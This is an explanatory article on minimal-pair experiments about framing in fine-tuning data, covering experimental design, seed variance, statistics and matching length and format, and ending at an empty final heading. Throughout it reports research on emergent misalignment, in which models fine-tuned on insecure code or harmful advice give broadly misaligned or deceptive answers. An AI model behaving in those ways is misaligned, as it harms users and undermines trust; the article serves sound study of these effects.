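# Minimal-pair experiments on framing in fine-tuning data

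## What a framing is, and how fine-tuning on it can change a model

A framing is the wording, metaphor, stance or surrounding context in which a writer presents content. Researchers test how framing affects a language model by writing pairs of texts that differ in framing and as little else as possible, training a separate copy of the model on each framing, and comparing the copies. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026) uses such pairs about animals. One pair is about animals trapped in ventilation ducts. In the moral version, there is "a moral duty" to get them out, and neglecting them is "a form of cruelty". In the procedural version, there is "a protocol" for getting them out, because animals left inside increase "obstruction and contamination risk".

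Either way, somebody has to open the duct and free the animal. Suppose one copy of a model trains on a thousand sentences like the moral one, and another copy on a thousand like the procedural one. The copies might differ only in the words they use about animals. They might differ in whether they side with the animal when its interests conflict with somebody's money. Or they might also differ on questions that don't involve animals, since a person who writes about duty and cruelty probably has views on other things too.

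### The disease problem

The idea of framing comes from psychology. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, although saving 200 of the 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400.

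Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, expresses this with a value function v. Saving 200 lives is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, so v(200) > ⅓v(600) and people choose the sure gain. Losing 400 is more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so v(−400) < ⅔v(−600) and people choose the gamble. Kühberger adds that the effect has persisted over hundreds of studies, though its size has varied.

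However, the disease problem is a less clean pair than it looks, because "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the gamble states both of its outcomes. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, an experiment with 1,697 people, traced part of the effect to such mismatches, but an effect remained among the 477 people who chose between fully described options. Anyone who builds pairs of training texts faces the same difficulty, because changing the wording tends to change what the text states.

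The word "frame" is also ambiguous. For Tversky and Kahneman, it meant the decision-maker's own conception of the choice, which the wording only partly controls. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates frames in communication, the words and presentation a speaker uses, from frames in thought, a person's understanding of the situation. In work on training data, framing means frames in communication. The experimenter controls these and tries to find out what they do inside the model.

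### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Druckman also distinguishes equivalence framing from emphasis framing, and much of the evidence about fine-tuning depends on this distinction. Equivalence framing gives logically the same facts in different words, such as 5% unemployment and 95% employment. Emphasis framing draws attention to different aspects of a matter. For example, a report on a Ku Klux Klan rally can treat it as a question of free speech or of public safety. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of families who lose their homes. One article can focus on children's right to safe housing and another on the cost of emergency shelters, and both can be accurate.

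Equivalence framing gives two readers the same facts, so a difference in their behaviour cannot come from the facts. Emphasis framing gives them different reasons, so each may simply be responding to the reasons given. Brugman reports that some communication researchers want to drop emphasis frames from the field on these grounds. Others reply that politicians and journalists do not confine themselves to equivalent wordings, so a field that studied only those would miss most of what framing does in public life. In practice, only about one in ten frames in political communication experiments is an equivalence frame.

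The ventilation pair is an example of emphasis framing because its two sentences differ in content. One describes a duty and the other a protocol, and only the protocol sentence gives the risk of contamination as a reason. A model that later mentions contamination may just have learned something about ducts. Metaphors raise the same issue, and Brugman classifies metaphorical frames as emphasis frames. Psychologists have, for example, compared describing crime as a beast with describing it as a virus.

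Strict equivalence is hard to achieve in training data, even for simple facts. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to get close to it in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They had a language model restate each of 191,817 factual claims in five framings, such as an appeal to authority or to consensus. They left out moralising, political and consequence-based framings, which typically bring in extra implications. A second model then checked whether each restatement kept the main assertion, and about 8% failed. Even the ones that passed are not strictly equivalent. For example, the "authoritative" version of a claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas attributes the information to "a widely recognized authority", which would be evidence for the claim if it were true. Most framings that people want to test in training data, such as approval,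 blame or a stated reason, are emphasis framings anyway.

### What fine-tuning does

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training consists of running the model over real text and adjusting its internal numbers, the weights, so that the tokens that actually occur become more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the loss. For a text of n tokens it is

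$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position t and $w_{<t}$ is everything before it. If the model gives "cruelty" (counted here as one token) a probability of 1% at the place where it occurs, that token adds about 4.6 to the sum. At 10% it adds 2.3. Nothing in the formula separates content from framing: the words that carry the framing enter the loss on the same terms as the words that carry the facts.

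However, an experimenter can leave some tokens out of the sum. De Lima and colleagues trained models to label claims as supported or refuted, and counted only the label's tokens. Their models read the framed claims as input but were not directly trained to write them. What a model could learn from a framing therefore depends on whether the framing's tokens are counted.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Researchers often freeze the original weights and train small additions to them, called low-rank adapters. The model then uses W + BA (up to a scaling factor) in place of a weight matrix W, where B has only a few columns and A has the same number of rows. This number is called the rank, and Brazilek and Dunn set it to 32. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Two models fine-tuned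 this way from the same starting point differ only in their adapters.

A base model has had only the first, large round of next-token training. It continues text and can imitate many kinds of writer. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which, according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), may include fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave. Brazilek and Dunn used base models to keep the effects of post-training out of their results. But base models do not reliably answer questions, so Brazilek and Dunn compared the probabilities that each model gave to prewritten answers.

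Fine-tuning texts mostly come in two forms. A chat example consists of a user's request and an assistant's reply, and trains the model in the assistant's role. Synthetic documents are machine-written articles, reports or stories that resemble ordinary web text. They can change how a model behaves as an assistant even if no assistant appears in them. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters later showed some of the characters' traits when acting as assistants.

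Many of the experiments measure emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after training on insecure code, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before.

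### Why training differs from prompting

Language models can show the disease-problem effect without fine-tuning when the framing is in the prompt. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models risky choices about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, each worded once as gains and once as losses. When the models saw only the scenario, the share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under the loss wording. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to this framing while reasoning models were not. The results are compatible because Chandramouli and Gernand had their models answer directly and switched off the thinking step of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

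The model's weights never change in an experiment of this kind, so Chandramouli and Gernand could test both wordings on the same model. They ran each version of each scenario 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Any difference between the answers to the two wordings came from the prompt or from chance in sampling.

Fine-tuning a model on the moral sentences produces a new model, which has to be compared with another new model fine-tuned on the procedural ones. (Each training set, with the models trained on it, is one arm of the experiment.) Both arms get the same test question, and no framing needs to be present when the model answers. But the two models may also differ by chance, because a training run involves random choices such as the order of the texts. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and researchers repeat each run with several seeds to see how much the results vary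 by chance. The number of runs grows quickly. Brazilek and Dunn tested ten features of wording, each present or absent, with five seeds and two base models, which required 200 fine-tuned models.

The prompt results are not a reliable guide to the effects of training. A reasoning model that makes the same choice under either wording has, in effect, worked out that the options are the same. Fine-tuning usually doesn't include that step. The loss rewards predicting the framed words, whether or not the model would have recognized the options as equivalent when asked to choose between them.

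### Three ways a framing could act

The least interesting possibility is that the model learns only vocabulary. After training on a thousand sentences about cruelty, it gives the word "cruelty" a higher probability wherever animals come up. Brazilek and Dunn found that their models had picked up words in this way rather than any position. In an earlier version of their study, they measured perplexity, a standard score of how badly a model predicts a text, on questions about animal welfare, and moral vocabulary and hedging both seemed to have strong effects. When they then built new pairs whose halves shared nearly all their animal-welfare words, the differences almost vanished.

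A framing could also teach a stance, making the model favour one conclusion over another. To test for this, Brazilek and Dunn wrote 50 items, each with two prepared answers. One answer sides with the animal, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion, for example by accepting a trade-off. Both use almost the same animal-welfare words, so familiarity with those words should help both about equally. The models trained on moral vocabulary still favoured the animal's side more than those trained on the procedural versions, which is hard to explain by word familiarity alone.

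The remaining possibility is that the model infers what kind of speaker would choose that wording. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, make the corresponding argument about human readers. Speakers do not choose at random among equivalent wordings, so their choice reveals something about them. Let C be a fact about the speaker, such as that she cares about animals. If speakers of whom C is true choose wording A over wording B more often than other speakers do, then by Bayes' rule P(C | A) > P(C | B). Suppose that half of all writers care about animals, and that 60% of those but only 20% of the rest would choose the moral wording over the procedural one. The probability that a writer cares about animals is then 75% given the moral wording and 33% given the procedural wording. Sher and McKenzie find strong evidence that wording conveys this kind of information in descriptions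 of a single proportion, such as survival versus mortality rates. They consider its role less clear for gambles like the disease problem.

Next-token training encourages a model to make the same inference. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents, and points out that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. *Story Imprinting* summarises the Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues, in which a base model can simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. In this account, narrow fine-tuning data act as evidence about which character that is. Similarly, Betley and colleagues suggest, based on controls in which the user asks for the insecure code, that the assistant's perceived intent matters as well as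 the content of its replies.

Questions about subjects other than animals can distinguish a learned stance from an inferred speaker. If the model has learned only a stance on animals, its answers about tax evasion or broken promises should not change, whereas a model that has inferred a moralising writer might well become stricter about those too. Questions about animals can't distinguish the two, because both predict a more sympathetic answer. The inferred character may also be someone the text is about, rather than its writer. The stories in *Story Imprinting* are in the third person and give no direct evidence about the assistant, yet the assistant took on traits from the people in them.

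## What a pair of training sets can and cannot show

Before asking whether a model has learned a stance or inferred a speaker, an experimenter has to show that the framing changed the model at all. Write F for the framed training set and N for the neutral one, which has the same content without the framing under test. Fine-tuning a model on F with seed s produces a new model, and Y(F, s) is a score for its behaviour, such as the percentage of its answers that a judge labels as misaligned. The framing effect is

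$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_s[Y(F,s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[Y(N,s)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over all the seeds the experimenter could have used. Because of this averaging, the effect belongs to the two training sets (given a starting model and training settings) and not to two particular models. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish in the same way between an artifact, meaning one trained model, and the procedure that produced it. They released 25 copies of Google's early language model BERT, trained with different starting weights and data orders, so that other researchers could tell the two apart.

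### Why the untrained model is the wrong baseline

In a hypothetical experiment, a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers before fine-tuning. A researcher fine-tunes five copies on framed documents and five on neutral ones, using the same five seeds for each group, and scores 1,000 answers from each copy.

| Seed | Framed | Neutral | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7% | 5 |
| 2 | 15% | 11% | 4 |
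| 3 | 9% | 6% | 3 |
| 4 | 14% | 9% | 5 |
| 5 | 10% | 7% | 3 |
| Mean | 12% | 8% | 4 |

The framed models misbehave 7 points more often than the model did before this fine-tuning. Training on the neutral documents alone raised the rate by 3 points, so 3 of the 7 points come from training on the topic at all, and the other 4 come from the framing.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can produce misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on two such datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic preferences and one with scatological themes. Of the coherent answers, 5.88% were misaligned after the aesthetic data and 4.52% after the scatological data. Someone who got 6% from framed documents and compared it only with the model before fine-tuning could easily credit the framing with an effect that other odd data would also have had.

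The untrained model is still necessary as a third reference. Suppose it had misbehaved in 12% of answers instead of 5%. The framing effect would still be 4 points, but the framed documents would have changed nothing and the neutral ones would have improved the model, which would matter to anyone deciding what to train on. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measure each fine-tuned model's change from its starting point. For twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets, they also train a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls hardly changed, so the changes in the models trained on harmful answers came from those answers rather than from the prompts or fine-tuning itself. These pairs differ in content rather than framing, but the same reasoning applies.

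### Selecting texts and rewriting them

A researcher can obtain F and N by searching a collection for texts that have the framing and texts that lack it, which is conditioning on the framing. The researcher can also rewrite every text in one collection both ways, which is intervening on the framing. In causal inference notation, conditioning estimates E[Y | framed] and intervening estimates E[Y | do(framed)], where "do" means that the researcher set the framing instead of finding it.

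Selecting texts by their framing also selects whatever tends to accompany it. People who write about animals in moral terms may also write more about farms and less about ventilation ducts, and a model trained on their texts learns from all of it. This bias can even reverse the sign of an effect. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of times a symbol occurs in the training data affects how well a model learns it. They trained small language models on strings from random automata, which are machines that emit symbols with fixed probabilities. When they set the count themselves, the error fell as the count rose. When they sampled data and recorded the count, the error at first rose with the count, peaking near 250 occurrences. The automata that rarely emitted a symbol happened to be easier to learn,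 and the uncontrolled comparison confused this difference with the effect of the count.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a design partway between selection and rewriting. It selects documents associated with a persona feature, a pattern in the model's internal activity, and uses a model to turn them into pairs of instructions and responses. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.42% of the time, compared with 3.96% after training on pairs made from random documents. This comparison controls for the effect of turning documents into pairs but not for their subject matter, so the difference of about 6.5 points can be attributed only to the selected documents as a whole, not to any one property of them.

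A language model told to change one thing when rewriting a text often changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with reward models, which score answers during training. The study added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether a review began with a vowel. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, not because of the vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

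Their remedy is to compare rewrites only with rewrites. In a framing experiment, the neutral arm should therefore go through the rewriter too. Reber and colleagues prove that the stray changes then cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the attribute. The first condition looks doubtful for framing, because a request for moral language may produce longer or more emotional text than a request for neutral language. Partly for this reason, experimenters also match the number of tokens.

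A researcher could save compute by training only one model, with half of the topics written in moral language and half in procedural language, and comparing its answers across topics. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) discusses designs of this kind, which treat the parts of one training set as separate units. They require that treating one unit does not affect the outcome of another, but framing experiments often look for such an effect. If moral sentences about ducts make the model moralise about everything, its answers shift on both halves of the topics, and comparing the halves shows no difference.

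### Counting runs instead of answers

How far off could the 4-point estimate be? The answer depends on what counts as one observation.

| One observation is | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| an answer (5,000 per arm) | 0.60 | 2.8 to 5.2 |
| a run (5 per arm) | 1.45 | 0.6 to 7.4 |
| a pair of runs with the same seed (5 pairs) | 0.45 | 2.8 to 5.2 |

The answer-level calculation uses the usual formula for two proportions, √(0.12 × 0.88/5,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/5,000) ≈ 0.0060. It assumes that all 5,000 answers in an arm are independent draws at a single rate. If they were, the five framed runs would differ only by sampling error, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, but their actual standard deviation is 2.5 points. Something in training made some runs worse than others, and it affected all 1,000 answers from each run. Scoring another 10,000 answers per run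 would shrink this interval without giving any information about what a sixth run would do. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls this mistake pseudoreplication and describes such data as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

Repeated answers to one question cause the same problem on a smaller scale. One measurement in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used 670 judged rows from only 52 distinct prompts.

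When runs are the units, the standard error depends on the variance between runs, which is 6.5 in the framed arm and 4 in the neutral arm. The standard error is √(6.5/5 + 4/5) ≈ 1.45. With so few runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is about 2.33 instead of 1.96. The interval still excludes zero, but it includes negligible effects.

Real runs can vary more than these invented ones. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training sets. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread of 7.7 points was larger than every difference they had been interpreting, while the usual error bar for their 1,000 test items was only ±3.4 points. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with 90% probability, they calculate that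 each arm needs about

$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Their own largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed 11 seeds per arm. In the invented example, where σ is about 2.3, an effect of 4 points needs 7 and an effect of 2 points needs 28.

Behaviour that training does not directly target may be the least stable. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.34 and 0.49, but the rate at which the models admitted their failures ranged from 0.257 to 0.903. This was reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own outputs and small differences can build up, so fine-tuning on fixed texts may well be steadier. But most framing experiments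 measure this kind of side effect, and in one experiment with documents about AI behaviour, two seeds reversed the result. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset, and acknowledge that their intervals cover only the choice of test items.

However, repeating the fine-tuning with more seeds doesn't show whether a result holds for other base models. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 43 models that differed in their pretraining seed, each fine-tuned with ten seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised.

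The test items are also a sample. Sellam and colleagues compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT and got a p-value of 0.005 when they allowed only for chance in the seeds. When they also allowed for chance in the choice of test items, the p-value rose to 0.132.

### When pairing by seed is legitimate

The paired calculation uses only the five differences, 5, 4, 3, 5 and 3. In the example, seeds that gave a high rate in one arm also gave a high rate in the other (correlation 0.93), and subtraction removes this shared variation. The differences have a standard deviation of 1 point, so the standard error is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. The multiplier is larger, at 2.78, because there are only five differences.

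This paired interval agrees with the answer-level one by coincidence. If the same five neutral rates had fallen on the seeds in the order 11, 6, 9, 7, 7, the answer-level and run-level intervals would be unchanged, but the paired interval would run from −0.8 to 8.8.

Pairing runs by seed makes sense when the seed controls the same things in both arms. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), the seed sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data. If F and N list the same items in the same order, a shared seed means that both adapters start from the same values and train on their versions of each item at the same step. If the sets differ in size, the shuffles differ and the runs have less in common. The researcher also has to choose the paired analysis in advance, because computing both the paired and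 unpaired intervals and reporting the narrower one makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Training runs with the same seed can still produce very different results. Feng and colleagues kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which makes no mathematical difference but changes how numbers are rounded. Across six such settings, the rate of admitted failures ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced it exactly. Both runs in a pair should therefore use the same hardware and settings.

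Five pairs are also too few to reach p < 0.05 on the sign-flip test that *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses. The test flips the signs of the paired differences in every possible combination and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. Five pairs have 32 combinations, so even when all five differences point the same way, as they do here, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. A sixth pair in the same direction would lower it to 0.03. The paired interval in the table looks more decisive because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which is hard to confirm with only five pairs.

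### Crossing, placebos and several rewrites

A single pair can't show whether a framing acts alone or only together with certain content. A factorial design crosses the two. For example, it could have framed and neutral versions of documents about harmful behaviour, and framed and neutral versions of documents about harmless behaviour. The quantity of interest is the interaction,

$$[Y(\text{framed, harmful}) - Y(\text{neutral, harmful})] - [Y(\text{framed, harmless}) - Y(\text{neutral, harmless})].$$

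If the framing adds 4 points with both harmful and harmless content, the interaction is zero and the framing has the same effect regardless of content. If it adds 4 points with harmful content and nothing with harmless content, the interaction is 4 points. The interaction combines the errors of four arms, so it needs about twice as many runs per arm as a simple difference for the same precision. Crossing many features quickly becomes impractical, since Brazilek and Dunn's ten features would require 1,024 arms.

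Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, used such designs with prompts instead of fine-tuning. They showed a Gemini model eight pieces of harmful financial advice as documents, and it gave no misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When they added a request to continue in the same style, 68% of its answers were misaligned. They also tested harmful and safe documents, matched in length to within two words, with and without the request, and concluded that harmful content was necessary for the effect but not sufficient.

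Placebo arms test whether any disturbance of the training data would have had the same effect. De Lima and colleagues reduced the weight that training gave to false claims in one framing, to see whether the model would then accept false claims in that framing. As a placebo, they did the same to an equal number of false claims picked at random from all framings. The random version raised acceptance of false claims by 0.109 overall, and raised it in nearly every framing, so weaker training on false claims was enough to make the model more gullible. Only the clustering of the targeted version's effects around related framings could be due to the framing. In an experiment with rewritten documents, the placebo could be a rewrite that changes as many words for an irrelevant purpose, such as putting the text in the style of a travel guide.

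The experiment still has only one framed dataset and one neutral one. If the framed set came from a single rewriting session, five seeds show only how that set behaves, and another session with the same instructions might give a difference of 2 points or 7. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) describes a similar error in prompting studies, the fixed-effect fallacy, in which researchers treat a sampled stimulus as if it were the only one possible. Researchers can address this by making several independent rewrites per framing and using a different one in each run. Liu and colleagues did the equivalent with ten separate sets of examples. The framing raised misalignment in all ten, but for financial advice the increase ranged from 11 to 41 points, so an experiment with only one of those sets could have found an increase anywhere in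 that range.

### Choosing the outcome in advance

Researchers can measure many behaviours in a fine-tuned model. If the framing has no effect and they test ten independent behaviours at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. They can also choose how to score each behaviour. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judges and thresholds, the misalignment rate varied from 3.7% to 12.9%, a spread more than twice the size of the framing effect in the invented example.

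So the researcher should write down the main outcome, the judge, the threshold and the analysis before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for a later experiment with reinforcement learning. One of their measures, how often the model obeyed a request to think in English, improved by 9.1 points, but they reported that it fell short of the threshold they had set beforehand. Exploration is still useful, and Gupta and colleagues ask only that researchers label it as exploration.

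### The objection that content never stays fixed

A critic can accept all these precautions and still deny that the experiment is about framing, because rewriting a sentence to change its framing always changes its meaning too. On this view, even the two sentences about the ventilation duct make different claims, and "the effect of framing with content held fixed" has no clear sense.

Researchers who study how texts affect human readers have the same problem. They want to know the effect of one feature of a text, but they can usually assign only whole texts at random. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of military service, which a text can mention in countless ways. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) separates the effect of a feature from the effect of assigning a text labeled as having it, because that text may also differ in other attributes. *Causal Effect Estimation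 with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) points out that even texts generated to vary in one feature can differ in topic and tone.

The best reply is to give up the stronger claim and state the result as an effect of the rewrite procedure. The two arms differed only in the rewriting, so the rewriting caused the difference in results. *AfriSyCo* (2026), which tests whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, limits its claim in a similar way. One of its prompts presents a false answer as correct, while another attributes that answer to an earlier response and asks the model to verify it. These prompts differ in more than assertiveness, so the paper reports a contrast between two families of prompts and uses a separate factorial design to vary assertiveness alone. Reber and colleagues go further and define the attribute by the instruction given to the rewriter, so changing the instruction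 changes the attribute.

This reply works, but it narrows the result. A developer deciding whether to write training documents in moral language can still use the narrower result, provided the documents come from the same procedure. It doesn't show whether wording matters apart from what it asserts. For the duct sentences, a further arm could come closer to answering that question by keeping the contamination risk in the moral version. If models trained on that version behaved like those trained on the original moral version, the missing risk would not explain the difference, although the duty still might.

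## Matching length, format and style between the two sets

A model that rewrites a document in moral language may also make it longer, turn a list of steps into a paragraph and choose rarer words. Any difference between models trained on the two sets could then come from these changes as well as from the moral language. If one of them produced the result, a developer who wrote moral documents with a different length or layout might not get it again.

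### Length

Suppose each arm has 5,000 examples, averaging 130 tokens in the framed arm and 100 in the neutral arm. The framed model then trains on 650,000 tokens and the neutral model on 500,000. The extra text could move the framed model further from its starting point. If any training on the topic raises the measured behaviour, this larger shift would look like a framing effect. The framed model may also learn to write longer answers, which give a judge more chances to find something objectionable.

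Length differences have already misled researchers who study emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective fine-tuning. The models seemed to recover very quickly, but this effect largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for response length.

The number of tokens also affects training. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four company datasets, whose examples differed about twentyfold in length. The token count explained about 60% of the variance in the final loss, while the loss before fine-tuning explained only 1 or 2%. With only four datasets, though, the effect of token count is hard to separate from that of their other differences. The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment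 to the weights) also rose slowly with the token count. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that 30% more tokens would raise it by about 5% for low-rank adapters and 11% for full fine-tuning, so the two arms can share one learning rate.

The table compares the usual remedies, assuming one pass over the data and a weight update after every 32 examples. The neutral arm always has 5,000 examples, 500,000 tokens and 157 updates (steps).

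| Remedy | Distinct framed examples | Framed tokens processed | Steps | Still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 650,000 | 157 | tokens |
| Rewrite to about 100 tokens | 5,000 | 500,000 | 157 | details lost in shortening |
| Cut the framed set | 3,846 | 500,000 | 121 | examples, topics, steps |
| Cut it, then train for 157 steps | 3,846 | 650,000 | 157 | examples, tokens, repetition |
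| Give every example equal weight in the loss | 5,000 | 650,000 | 157 | tokens, weight per token |

Only rewriting matches all three counts, because the number of tokens is the number of examples times their average length. But rewriting also changes the content. Cutting 30 tokens from the framed text means dropping a detail or compressing the framing, and padding the neutral text adds material that the framed text lacks. A researcher with plenty of data can instead select texts of similar length. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) did this when studying how the diversity of training data affects performance. It restricted all responses to about 500 tokens and found the same relationship as without the limit.

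Cutting the framed set to 3,846 examples equalises the tokens but leaves the framed arm with 1,154 fewer examples. Dropping the same items from the neutral arm would bring the token gap back. *DataEvolver* (2026), which tests a system for cleaning up training data, used this kind of control by training one model on prepared data and another on raw data, with 1.5 million tokens each. The model trained on prepared data still scored higher on the Alpaca benchmark, by 52.1 to 39.3. For framing, the cut is a good second test. If the framed arm still shows more of the behaviour with no more tokens and fewer steps, extra training on framed text can't be the reason. But if the neutral texts themselves reduce the behaviour, the neutral arm's additional examples widen the gap.

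Equalising steps is a separate problem from equalising tokens. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) trained for one pass at every data budget, and acknowledges that its comparison of budgets therefore confounds the effect of more data with that of more updates. In the example here, with 32 examples per batch, the uncut arms already take the same number of steps, and after the cut the framed arm can match the other arm's step count only by repeating some examples. If the training code instead fills each batch with 4,000 tokens, the uncut framed arm takes 163 steps against the other arm's 125, and cutting the framed set equalises both tokens and steps.

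Weighting the loss does little to correct for a difference in length between the framed and neutral arms. If the loss is an average over tokens, an example of 200 tokens counts four times as much as one of 50. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model that Nvidia fine-tuned first with this average and then with one that counts every conversation equally, to reduce the dominance of long outputs. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) warns that equal weighting encourages brevity, and uses a compromise under which the 200-token example would count twice as much as the 50-token one. But these choices set the relative weight of examples within one training run. The two arms train separately, and each already averages its own loss, so reweighting does not remove the framed arm's additional 150,000 tokens. It only makes each token in that arm count about 23% less than a neutral one.

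### Layout, prompts and the position of the framing

If the rewriter writes protocols as numbered lists and moral appeals as paragraphs, as is natural, the two arms will differ in layout throughout. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) changed the format of prompts in datasets of bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and insecure code, without changing the prompts' content. It found that format alone can strongly affect how well a dataset induces misalignment. Earlier comparisons had found bad advice more effective than insecure code, and part of that difference may therefore come from the advice-seeking format.

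The simplest control is to require plain paragraphs in both arms and to strip headings, bullets and bold type from both with the same script. The framing should also come at the same point in each text, because in next-token training a sentence about duty is context only for the words after it, so at the end of a text it is context for nothing. Both arms should use the same type of text, either documents or chats, because models are usually trained on every word of a document but often only on the assistant's reply in a chat.

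That last difference also changes what counts as equal length. If the 30 extra tokens are all in the user's request and the loss counts only the reply, both arms learn to write the same amount of text, and cutting the framed set would create a mismatch. Researchers should match the tokens that enter the loss and report the other tokens separately. They should also check how many texts exceed the training code's maximum length, since the code will truncate more texts in the longer arm.

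Reusing the same prompts in both arms controls topic and layout together. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal* (2026) has 24 such datasets, with an aligned and a misaligned version for each of twelve combinations of subject and task. Both versions use the same split into 4,100 training and 400 test items, so they differ only in the responses.

In their emergent-misalignment benchmark, Domingues and colleagues have such controls for twelve of thirteen harmful datasets. They measure each change as a share of the room left for a behaviour to get worse,

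$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where r is the rate of misaligned answers. If the rate rises from 20% to 40%, Δ is 0.25. Averaged over eight behaviours and eight models, Δ was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 after control training. For deception the controls averaged −0.114, which means that harmless answers made the models somewhat less deceptive. That is the situation in which a neutral arm with more examples would exaggerate a framing effect.

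The thirteenth dataset is insecure code. Its control, a set of secure code, shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. When Domingues and colleagues trained Ministral-3-14B on the secure code, Δ reached 0.275, more than the average for the harmful datasets, while no other control exceeded 0.090. They treat this as a possible confound, since part of the shift may come from training on code in general. The mismatched prompts alone can't explain the result, because the other seven models stayed below 0.090 on the same secure code, and Ministral was also the model that changed most under harmful training. But it is unknown how much of Ministral's change under insecure code came from the insecurity. Even when two datasets share prompts, their answers can still differ in length and style.

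### Sentence style and fluency

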